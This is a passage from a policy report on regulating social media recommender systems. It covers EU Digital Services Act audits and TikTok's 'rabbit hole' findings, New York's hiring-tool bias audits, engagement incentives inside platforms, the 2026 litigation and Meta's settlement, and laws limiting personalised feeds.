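Auditors paid by the operator have a reason not to upset their client. In Meta's case, the limits on what Guidehouse could see may matter more than who paid it, because a completely independent reviewer with the same data would also have missed the drop in reach. Imana and colleagues recommend that reviewers also run test ads. Their 36 pairs of ads cost at most $20 per ad, or $1,440 in total.

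## Audits and risk assessments required by law

Most of the auditors described in the previous section could use only data they collected themselves or data a company agreed to share. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services pose, pay for a yearly audit and open some of their data to researchers. These rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population.

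### How the DSA works

The European Board for Digital Services (2026), a body of national regulators, describes most of the yearly cycle in its second report on systemic risks.

1. Risk assessment (Article 34). Every year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks, the company must assess the systemic risks that its service creates. These include risks to minors, well-being and public debate, and the company has to consider how its recommender contributes to them.
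2. Mitigation (Article 35). The company must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks, which can include changing the recommender.
3. Audit (Article 37). An independent firm gives an opinion on each obligation: positive, positive with comments, or negative. The company has a month to respond to any recommendations.
4. Data access (Article 40). Researchers can study data that are already public on the platform. Those approved by a national regulator can also request internal data for work on systemic risks.
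5. Publication (Article 42). The company publishes its risk assessment, the audit and its response, minus confidential details.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules on the largest platforms. It first issues preliminary findings, and the company can then inspect the evidence and reply. If the Commission still finds a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for $186 billion in revenue in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*), which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion.

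### What an audit opinion means

Each platform chooses and pays its own auditor. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) reports that three large accounting and consulting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits.

The auditor must give a "reasonable assurance" opinion, a term from financial auditing. This means the auditor has enough evidence to state, with high but not absolute confidence, that the company met an obligation in all material respects. In a weaker "limited assurance" opinion, the auditor states only that it noticed nothing wrong.

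The value of this confidence depends on what the auditor checked. An auditor can be very sure that a company has a documented process for assessing risks to teenagers without knowing what teenagers see. Albert read all nineteen first-round reports and found that, for Articles 34 and 35, auditors had mostly checked only procedures like this. At least three recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but did not say whether any particular feature should have had one.

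*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found that the first audits followed a general standard for assurance work. Under this standard, auditors inspect documents, watch a procedure, question staff, get confirmation from third parties or repeat a procedure themselves. These methods work for financial accounts, where a control that functions today will probably function tomorrow. But a recommender responds to each user and changes all the time, so a check at one moment can miss a lot.

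The company's explanations can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite a test in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to some accounts, although those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who confirmed that TikTok offers explanations, but didn't check them against an account's behaviour, would miss the error. Solarova and colleagues want auditors to also test with simulated users, as in the test-account studies of the previous section.

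### The Commission's findings on TikTok

TikTok is the best test case for whether these checks catch a proxy problem, because the company, its auditor and the Commission have all had to consider the same recommender. In 2026 the Commission issued three preliminary findings against TikTok. The July finding concerned minors' accounts, and the other two concerned how the app keeps people watching.

In February, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) described a design that keeps rewarding users with new videos and puts them in "autopilot mode". A second preliminary finding, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, followed on 6 November. According to the Commission, the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of that kind the feed recommends. This can create a "rabbit hole", such as a long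 run of videos about sadness, isolation or body image.

| | February: addictive design | November: rabbit holes |
|---|---|---|
| Design in question | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender | A recommender that repeats whatever a user has watched or liked |
| What TikTok failed to assess properly | Signs of compulsive use, such as minors' use at night and how often people open the app | How recommendations lead users into repeated, harmful exposure |
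| Measures that seem ineffective | Screen-time tools and parental controls | Tools that vary or refresh the feed, and the "not interested" button |
| Changes the Commission wants | Limits on infinite scroll, breaks that work at night, a changed recommender | More weight on explicit preferences, no reliance on viewing time, easier controls |
| TikTok's reply | "categorically false and entirely meritless" | "fundamentally inaccurate" |

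TikTok also told the Associated Press that it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see (Chan, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, 2026). Both findings were still preliminary in November. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) reports that there have been five preliminary findings against TikTok since the investigations began, and that the company has faced no far-reaching consequences so far.

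The November case is unusual because it concerns videos that break neither the law nor TikTok's rules. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials gave the example of "what I eat in a day" videos, which can be harmless individually but harmful when someone watches hundreds of them. Scoring the quality of each video can't detect this harm because it depends on the sequence. Officials believed the case was the first enforcement action anywhere to directly challenge a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

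The Commission's evidence sounds substantial. According to Martin, its investigators studied about 20,000 videos, consulted specialists in mental health and system design, and drew on TikTok's internal records. They concluded that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that "not interested" stops working after a while. But the Commission keeps its specific testing methods secret to prevent platforms from gaming them, so outsiders can't tell whether the 20,000 videos came from thousands of accounts or a handful. TikTok has the right to check the evidence, and its detailed reply may matter more than its press statement. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) points out that the findings agree with Amnesty International's tests of TikTok.

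### What TikTok and its auditor concluded

TikTok had already described the problem in its 2025 risk assessment, calling it "Concentrated Content", according to *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026). The company acknowledged that personalised recommendations can narrow what people see, and that repeatedly watching similar videos may harm well-being even if every video follows the rules.

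TikTok then rated the severity of the risk as medium-high and its probability as "likely", which gave a medium-high risk before any safeguards and a medium risk after them. These ratings cover all "Online Engagement Risks", a category that includes rabbit holes, extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. An improvement on dangerous challenges could therefore lower the rating even if rabbit holes got worse.

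TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", meaning models that avoid recommending a series of similar videos on sensitive themes. Isola found no statement of how much repetition these models allow. The evidence for the lower rating includes TikTok's removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges, but dispersion applies to videos that TikTok doesn't remove. The company could double its removals without changing how many permitted videos about sadness a teenager sees in a row. TikTok reported how many people had adopted the tools that users operate themselves, but not whether those tools worked.

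TikTok may well have had better evidence. Martin relays a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, which found that the company had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of users. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Comparing the control group with other users could show whether the changes reduced exposure, but not whether they would have saved Nasca. As the section on testing explained, a control group of that size is hard to justify for a protective measure.

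TikTok's auditor could have asked for such a comparison, but in the 2024 audit it issued a "disclaimer of opinion" on Articles 34 and 35, meaning that it declined to reach a conclusion. The auditors of Facebook, Instagram and AliExpress did the same.

| | Did TikTok assess this risk properly? | Do its safeguards work? |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, 2025 | Yes | Partly: risk falls from medium-high to medium |
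| Auditor, 2024 | No opinion | No opinion |
| Commission, November 2026 (preliminary) | No | No |

The auditors were following guidance from their industry group, the European Contact Group. The group advises firms in many cases not to give an opinion on an obligation while the Commission is investigating the platform over it. The official reason is that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. As a result, audits often give no opinion where there is most reason to suspect harm. TikTok kept the same auditor for the second round.

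### What happened to a critical auditor

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored the industry guidance. It gave X negative opinions on risk assessment and mitigation, partly because X had not properly assessed how its recommender affects systemic risks. X had a policy of leaving borderline posts up but limiting their reach. FTI also criticised X for treating this policy only as a safeguard, when it might create risks too.

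X refused to implement these recommendations, citing the Commission's open investigation. It then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the industry group. BDO withheld its opinion on the obligations under investigation. The law allows a platform to change auditors, and some other EU audit rules require it, so the change alone proves little. But the timing looks bad, and other firms will have noticed that FTI lost the contract.

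A platform can also receive a critical audit opinion and not act on it. In 2026, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second time in a row, and Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age checks. The audits also don't cover what a company later promises to do. In the report published by X (2025), the auditor gives no opinion or assurance on X's separate account of how it is implementing the audit.

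### The second and third rounds

KPMG's magazine Compact (2026) reports that positive audit opinions rose from 72% to 79% between the first and second audit years, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. Nineteen platforms still got at least one negative opinion. In both years the positive, commented and negative opinions add up to 100%, so the figures seem to leave out disclaimers, where the auditor gives no opinion. If they do, the overall results look better when an obligation moves from "negative" to "no opinion", as X's did.

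According to KPMG (2025), content moderation attracted the most negative opinions in the second round of audits, especially the rules on complaints, trusted flaggers and misuse. The Commission's requests for information focused mostly on risk assessment and mitigation, followed by recommender systems. KPMG audits some of these platforms, so it has an interest in how the audit system looks, but this contrast doesn't make auditors look good, because they find the most fault with procedures that are easy to check, such as whether a complaint gets an answer.

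The 2026 reports began to appear in late November. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), written while some were still missing, traces four topics across 12 services, namely age checks, generative AI, scams and the EU's guidelines on protecting minors. Ranking comes up only indirectly, through the guidelines, under which platforms should give children's explicit choices more weight than their behaviour. Meta told regulators that it had "fully integrated" the guidelines, but without a measure of what teenagers on Instagram now see, nobody outside Meta can tell how much this changed their feeds.

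TikTok's 2026 report still counts activity in at least one area, the labelling of AI-generated videos. The company labelled 75.7 million in a year, but Scott and Jahangir could not tell what share of all AI-generated videos this was. They also caution that the risk reports and audits don't address whether companies are keeping users safe.

Campaigners have reached a similar view of the earlier reports. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* looked at how platforms assess risks to public debate and found consolidation rather than the learning the two organisations had hoped for. They want platforms to publish indicators that outsiders could use to check whether a safeguard works. The European Board for Digital Services' July 2026 report warns that recommenders built to maximise engagement may lead to compulsive use and amplify harmful content, but it deliberately avoids calling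 any safeguard a good or best practice. That caution fits the evidence, but it leaves auditors without a benchmark.

### Researchers' access to data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act could supply some of the missing evidence by giving researchers access to platforms' internal data. The detailed rules for this access took effect on 29 October 2025. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks the project's purpose, funding, independence from commercial interests and data security before it sends the platform a request. The platform can ask for changes to the request if, for example, the data would expose trade secrets.

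With this access, a researcher could count how many 13- to 17-year-olds received more than 50 videos about sadness in a day. By late 2026, it had been available for only about a year. None of the TikTok audits in the previous section used it, and the newest still relied on test accounts.

Researchers have struggled to get even public data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access to it too burdensome. That December it fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, including the one on researchers' access. KPMG expects the new rules on internal data to widen the scope of future audits, so auditors may at least start checking whether platforms answer researchers' requests.

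### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City requires a much narrower kind of audit. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to score or rank candidates have had to get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and notify candidates.

The law requires auditors to calculate an impact ratio for each group. If a tool selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. A tool that selects 30% of men and 24% of women has an impact ratio of 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8 for women. If the tool scores candidates, the auditor instead of the selection rate uses the share of each group that scores above the overall median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a very low one and keep using the tool.

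In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found only 18 posted audit reports and 13 posted notices to candidates. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law applies only if a tool largely replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider can't tell whether an employer with no posted audit uses no tool, believes that its recruiters have the final say, or is ignoring the rule.

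New York City did little to check whether companies complied with the law. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller's office reported that the responsible city agency had received only two complaints in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Relying on complaints is a poor strategy because a rejected candidate has no easy way to learn that a tool ranked them, let alone that an audit is missing.

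The DSA avoids the worst of these problems because the Commission publicly designates the platforms that must comply. TikTok can't decide that the rules don't apply to it, and a missing report is obvious. The New York law's one advantage is that every audit must report a number that describes what the tool does to people, while DSA audits of recommenders often contain no comparable number.

### Paperwork or a record for enforcement

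Albert argues that these audits mostly certify paperwork. He thinks even a critical audit like FTI's can turn a social problem into a checklist of documents and internal controls, and he sees very little value in the current audits on systemic risks. But he acknowledges that they give outsiders a baseline view of how companies try to comply.

The case for the risk assessments is better, because the Commission has used them. It analysed TikTok's reports for the February finding. In November, it noted that TikTok had identified some of the risks but failed to analyse them properly. On 3 December, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) took the same approach to scam advertisements. Meta had named the risk in its reports, and the risk stayed largely unchanged through the first four. A company that has reported a risk four years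 in a row will find it hard to argue that nobody could have known about it.

Audits contribute much less to this record. The Commission's listed evidence for the February finding includes risk assessments, internal data, TikTok's answers to its questions, published research and interviews with experts, but no audit reports. Although the list may be incomplete, an auditor who declined to give an opinion has little to add to a case.

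Using the risk assessments as evidence could also make them vaguer, because a company's lawyers will want to avoid clear admissions that regulators could quote against it. The DSA limits this problem because an inadequate assessment is itself a breach, so a company also takes a risk by writing too little. It would also help if the Commission were more lenient with a company that measured a problem honestly and tried to fix it than with one that never looked.

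I think the risk assessments are worth having mainly because a regulator can demand the data behind them. Without a regulator who has that power, they would be close to worthless, as New York's experience suggests. The regulator also has to act, and the TikTok investigation took more than two and a half years to produce a preliminary finding on rabbit holes.

### When passing the audit becomes the goal

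Audit metrics are subject to Goodhart's law too. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* describes how Volkswagen wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how its diesel cars ran during them. A platform could similarly recognise an auditor's test accounts and give them a milder feed. TikTok does seem to treat some automated accounts differently, which makes this plausible, though nobody has shown that it gives auditors a milder feed.

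A company can also game an audit metric without deception. Suppose a regulator allowed at most three videos about sadness in any ten consecutive videos. Someone who watches 300 videos in an evening could still see 90 about sadness. The platform could also classify videos about loneliness and break-ups separately, and the sequence would pass while feeling much the same to the viewer. New York's impact ratio has a similar weakness. If a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each are above the median, the ratio is a perfect 1.0, even if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers and all ten are men.

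The article on the measurement trap recommends using several evaluators with different incentives, regularly holding independent reviews of whether a metric still tracks what it should, and retiring any metric that nobody has revalidated by a set date. The Commission's secret tests are harder to game than a published threshold, but a company that wants to comply can't run them on a new version of its feed before launch. A sensible compromise would be to publish the outcome that matters, such as how often minors get long runs of similar videos, and keep the particular accounts and search terms private.

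### Evidence that harm has fallen

The DSA has changed some products. TikTok withdrew its Lite Rewards programme from the EU after the Commission objected that the company had launched it without first assessing the risks. The programme gave users points for activities such as watching videos, so withdrawing it removed a direct incentive to spend more time on the app, although nobody has published how much time people spent on it afterwards. Meta has promised easier ways to report illegal content and contest moderation decisions, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. These changes should help people already harmed by a post, but they don't change what the feed recommends.

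There is no good evidence yet that mandatory audits or risk assessments have reduced harm from ranking systems. The test accounts in France, Italy and Sweden that got so many harmful videos in 2026 were using a service that the DSA had covered for more than two years. Nobody ran the same test before the law took effect, so the rate could have been even higher then. Neither the 2024 study nor the Comptroller's review of the New York law measured whether hiring became fairer.

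A platform could easily fill this gap with a test. Suppose 1% of teenagers currently get a long run of videos about sadness on a given day, and TikTok expects a new ranking formula to lower this to 0.8%. TikTok would need about 35,000 teenagers in each group to detect the change, according to the sample-size formula in the section on testing, and it could measure the result from its logs without a survey. An auditor could then check the test's design, recompute the result and give an opinion on whether the measure was "effective", the word the law uses.

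## Business obstacles to measures that work

Even when a measure reduces harm in a test, someone at the company has to decide to launch it. That decision depends partly on what the company pays its staff for, how long it waits for results and how much revenue it is willing to lose.

### What companies reward

Product teams are rewarded for short-term gains in usage, according to Moehring and colleagues, and investors favour companies that can deliver large audiences to advertisers. The Knight-Georgetown Institute adds that companies often tie promotions and bonuses to engagement. An engineer whose bonus depends on how often people open the app has a personal reason not to launch a safety change that makes them open it less.

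Short tests make this worse. A platform may run thousands of them a year, but most platforms don't keep holdout groups for longer than a quarter, according to the institute. If a change lowers use at first but benefits the platform a year later, the team that proposed it may have only the early drop to show at its next review.

The revenue of a platform funded by advertising is roughly the number of sessions, times the ads people see per session, times the price per ad. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) lists fifteen objectives that can move a platform's recommendations away from independent advice, with creating space for ads and keeping users engaged as separate objectives. These two can conflict. In a test described in Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021), switching off the ranking made users' experience worse but earned Facebook more money,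 perhaps because people scrolled past more ads to find the posts they wanted.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute sees more innovation at companies that don't depend on ordinary advertising, such as LinkedIn and Hinge, where some users pay. Subscriptions only partly solve the problem, since a company that relies on renewals still has a reason to maximise retention.

### One launch decision under seven rules

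In an example with invented figures, a new formula reduces the number of users who report harassment each week by 10%, from 500,000 to 450,000. It also lowers sessions by 0.2%, with a 95% range of −0.32% to −0.08% after two weeks. The platform has 100 million sessions a day, shows 20 ads in each and earns $5 per 1,000 ads.

| Rule | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions must not fall significantly | Reject | The whole range is below zero |
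| The whole range must be above −0.5% | Launch | The worst plausible loss is 0.32% |
| The whole range must be above −0.3% | Extend the test | The estimate is within the limit, but the range isn't |
| Give up at most 0.03% of sessions for each 1% cut in harassment | Launch | A 10% cut justifies a loss of 0.3% |
| The team's half-year target is 1% more sessions | Reject | The change costs a fifth of the target |
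| The team's half-year target is 15% less harassment | Launch | The change delivers two thirds of the target |
| Decide after a 12-month holdout | Launch for most users | The early loss may shrink or grow |

The platform earns $3.65 billion a year, so the change would cost it about $7.3 million if the number of ads per session stayed the same. There would be 2.6 million fewer weekly reports of harassment over the year, at a cost of about $2.80 each. Many executives would probably accept that price if they saw it, but they never see it when the decision rule is based only on sessions.

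The first rule also makes it easier for a change to pass if the test is weak. With a quarter as many users, the range would be about −0.44% to +0.04%, and the same change would pass.

Small losses add up over many launches, so executives have reason to worry about them. A company can set a yearly budget for these losses and use it for the changes that prevent the most harm.

### Facebook's "bad for the world" test

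*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes an internal summary of Facebook experiments. Facebook trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world" and moved those posts down the feed. People saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. According to the summary, the results were good except for the drop in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach".

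The team then demoted more posts, but less strongly. This version left more objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first, but it did not reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

This is good evidence that concern about sessions weakened a measure that worked, though the approved version still improved on the old feed. Roose and colleagues give no figures for either version, so outsiders can't judge whether Facebook gave up a large reduction in harm to avoid a tiny loss of sessions. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, replied that the company never changes the News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent. His statement is compatible with the summary, since a drop in sessions can block a change without being the only consideration.

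Other measures met political objections. Facebook employees had built a model to demote "hate bait", posts that stay within the rules but attract many hateful comments. Two people who knew about the discussions told Roose and colleagues that Facebook limited the model to groups after its policy team found that using it on pages would mainly affect right-wing publishers. For a similar reason, policy executives vetoed a tool that would have told people when they had interacted with false news.

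Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this work, disputed both accounts. He said the notifications had worked less well than Facebook hoped, and that using the hate-bait model on pages could punish publishers for their followers' comments. Opponents could also have flooded a page with abuse to reduce its reach. This last objection is serious, because the model would have given people a new way to game the ranking.

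After the November 2020 election, Facebook temporarily gave more weight to its quality scores for news publishers. Large mainstream outlets became more visible and hyperpartisan pages less so. Some employees wanted to keep this "nicer news feed", but Facebook executive Guy Rosen said the company had always meant the change to be temporary. This case is weaker evidence that a company dropped a measure that worked, because Roose and colleagues report which publishers gained visibility but not whether users were better informed.

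### TikTok's screen-time prompt

A company can also keep a measure that barely works because it judges the measure by the wrong metric. TikTok built a tool that prompts teenagers by default after 60 minutes of use a day. In tests, their average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or 1.4%, according to internal documents quoted in a complaint by Kentucky's attorney general. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) reports these passages, which were readable because the state had redacted them badly.

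TikTok measured the tool's success by whether media coverage improved public trust in the platform, so the tool could count as a success even if no teenager went to bed earlier. One project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent", and another employee said the goal was to contribute to daily active users and retention. The complaint alleges that TikTok did not revisit the issue after the tests.

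TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, said the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. He also pointed to safety features TikTok had introduced voluntarily, including default screen-time limits. His point about context is fair for the chat messages, because one employee's remark need not be company policy, but it applies less to the 1.5-minute figure, which is a test result.

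Labour costs are another obstacle. Allyn and colleagues report that TikTok knew its feed could place users in "filter bubbles" after 30 minutes of continuous use. According to an internal document, more moderators could label content, but this "requires large human efforts".

### What the 2026 trials showed about internal metrics

Trials over social media design revealed more about how Meta sets its goals. In the first Los Angeles trial, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley argued that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and worsened her mental health.

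Aletihad (2026) reports that jurors saw emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Mark Zuckerberg aimed to raise time spent by double-digit percentages. Zuckerberg testified that Meta used to have such goals but had since changed its approach. But the Daily Journal describes later documents with "milestones" in which daily use of Instagram rises from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026, a 15% increase. Zuckerberg disputed the plaintiff's reading of these milestones, and a milestone can be a forecast rather than a target.

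A vague goal can turn back into a proxy. In a 2022 performance review, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, wrote that the main goal was to keep the app culturally relevant, "as measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens", according to California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*. The review matters because it is more recent than most of the documents about time spent, which dated from 2017 or 2018.

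Zuckerberg defended time spent as one of the few ways to compare a company's progress with its competitors', and said that "if something is valuable, people will do it more". That is often true, but it assumes that the proxy tracks the goal, which is least likely when use is compulsive. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) reports that the plaintiff's lawyer also showed documents about increasing the time 10-year-olds spend on Instagram, whose minimum age is 13. Zuckerberg replied that he didn't remember the context of an email more than ten years old.

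On 25 March 2026 the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming Kaley. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. In June the trial judge refused to order a new trial, and in July both companies appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The companies had argued that the case encroached on Section 230, the US law that protects platforms from liability for what other people post. Kaley's lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay to avoid Section 230. YouTube also argued that it isn't a social media platform.

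The day before, a New Mexico jury had returned a separate verdict against Meta, which the state accused of breaking consumer protection law (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). Jurors in that case watched Zuckerberg's deposition about internal research findings on young users' negative experiences (Lee, 2026). The second Los Angeles case ended without a verdict when Snap, the last defendant, settled during jury selection in November, after Alphabet, Meta and TikTok had settled (CBS News, *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*, 2026).

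The Los Angeles verdict is weaker evidence about metrics than the documents are. Jurors decided whether the companies had been negligent toward one person, not whether a target for time spent is harmful in general. An appeals court could still overturn the verdict.

### The states' settlement with Meta

Legal costs can affect a company's decision about what to launch. On 26 August 2026, eight days into a federal trial, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. The judge approved the agreement with the 29 states in the federal case the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

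According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), Meta must by default limit users under 18 to two hours a day and block their access from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. These restrictions are much stronger than a prompt that a teenager can dismiss. Meta must also offer these users a feed without personalisation, but uptake may be low because it is optional.

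A company that restricts teenagers on its own may send them to a rival, which costs it revenue without giving the teenagers more sleep. Meta's teen social media settlement addresses this obstacle with a condition that Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, call a catch. About $5 billion of the settlement money depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar duties and comparable payments. If they do, Meta owes that money and its own limits for teenagers tighten to one hour a day, with no access from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

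The settlement does not restrict infinite scroll or require a new ranking formula. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data and staff, and Meta must correct any material weakness, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Most of the duties last ten years, and courts can enforce them, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The duty to respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours could itself become a poor proxy, because Meta could meet the target with fast, unhelpful replies.

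### The "Better Feeds" proposals

Moehring and colleagues argue that most attempts at regulation ignore the incentives inside companies. Several of their proposals in *Better Feeds* would make those incentives public.

| Proposal | Obstacle it addresses | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the formula's inputs and weights | Outsiders can't see what the feed rewards | Publishers can exploit the weights |
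| Publish the metrics used to judge product teams | Rewards for engagement stay hidden | Managers can still reward growth informally |
| Run holdouts of at least 12 months, with published and audited results | Short tests favour quick gains | Holdouts are costly for small platforms |
| Give minors a default feed designed for long-term value, or one without personalisation if the company knows too little about that value | Few people change their settings | The company chooses how to measure long-term value |

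Publishing team metrics is the most direct of these remedies. The documents about time spent became public only after years of litigation, and routine disclosure would have revealed the same priorities much earlier. X already publishes its weights, which lets outsiders check what its feed favours, but nobody has shown that publishing them made the feed less harmful.

The holdout proposal would help a team defend a change that looks bad after two weeks, but not one that permanently reduces use, such as a change that stops people scrolling at night. To justify such a change, the company has to measure a harm as well as retention and accept a trade-off between them.

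### Laws that limit personalised feeds

Lawmakers have mostly targeted personalisation itself. According to Moehring and colleagues, American legislators introduced more than 75 bills on social media algorithms in 35 states in 2023 and 2024. More than a dozen became law, and companies or their allies challenged many of those in court.

New York's SAFE for Kids Act (2024) bars platforms from giving under-18s a feed based on their personal data unless a parent consents. It takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the rules proposed in September 2025. California's SB 976 (2024) contains a similar ban. At first it covers only users the platform knows are minors. From January 2027, platforms must also take steps to establish users' ages.

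NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, challenged the California law on free-speech grounds. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (September 2025), a federal appeals court let the limits on feeds stand for the time being but blocked a rule that hid like counts from minors by default. Meta has since agreed to hide them anyway, as part of its settlement of the states' litigation over harm.

The free-speech objection has some legal support. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and ordering of posts under its own content standards as expression that the First Amendment protects. The Court left open whether that protection extends to a feed that responds only to what users do. A ranking that reflects editorial judgement, such as a preference for reliable news, may therefore have stronger protection than one that only maximises clicks.

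The EU's Digital Services Act takes a milder approach. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, for adults as well as minors. Platforms can still make the option inconvenient. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, which had complained that Facebook and Instagram kept returning users to the profiled feed. The court ordered Meta to let Dutch users make a lasting choice of feed.

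There is little evidence on how many people use such options, and most of it does not come from options offered under this law. The low opt-out rate on Twitter, described in the section on user controls, suggests that most people stay on the default even when platforms must offer a choice.

### What users could lose

Many people like personalised feeds, and a ban would take those feeds away from them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that chronological feeds can lead users to switch back to personalised ones, expose them to more harmful content and encourage accounts to post constantly. Chronological feeds also make little sense on Netflix or Spotify, where users don't follow other people's posts. A teenager who follows several accounts about extreme dieting would still see a feed full of dieting posts if it were chronological. Moehring and colleagues therefore oppose blanket bans, and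 argue that a personalised feed can serve users well if the company optimises it for something better than short-term engagement.

Some safety measures do not reduce engagement. Facebook's weaker demotion of "bad for the world" posts did not, and some of the feeds reordered to reduce hostility caused no detectable drop either. A company that finds such a measure has little excuse for not launching it.

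But these examples probably understate the conflict. Facebook kept adjusting its demotion until sessions stopped falling, so the version it launched was bound to show no drop in sessions. The objectionable posts that the first version would have removed stayed in people's feeds, and showing fewer of them would have led people to use Facebook somewhat less.
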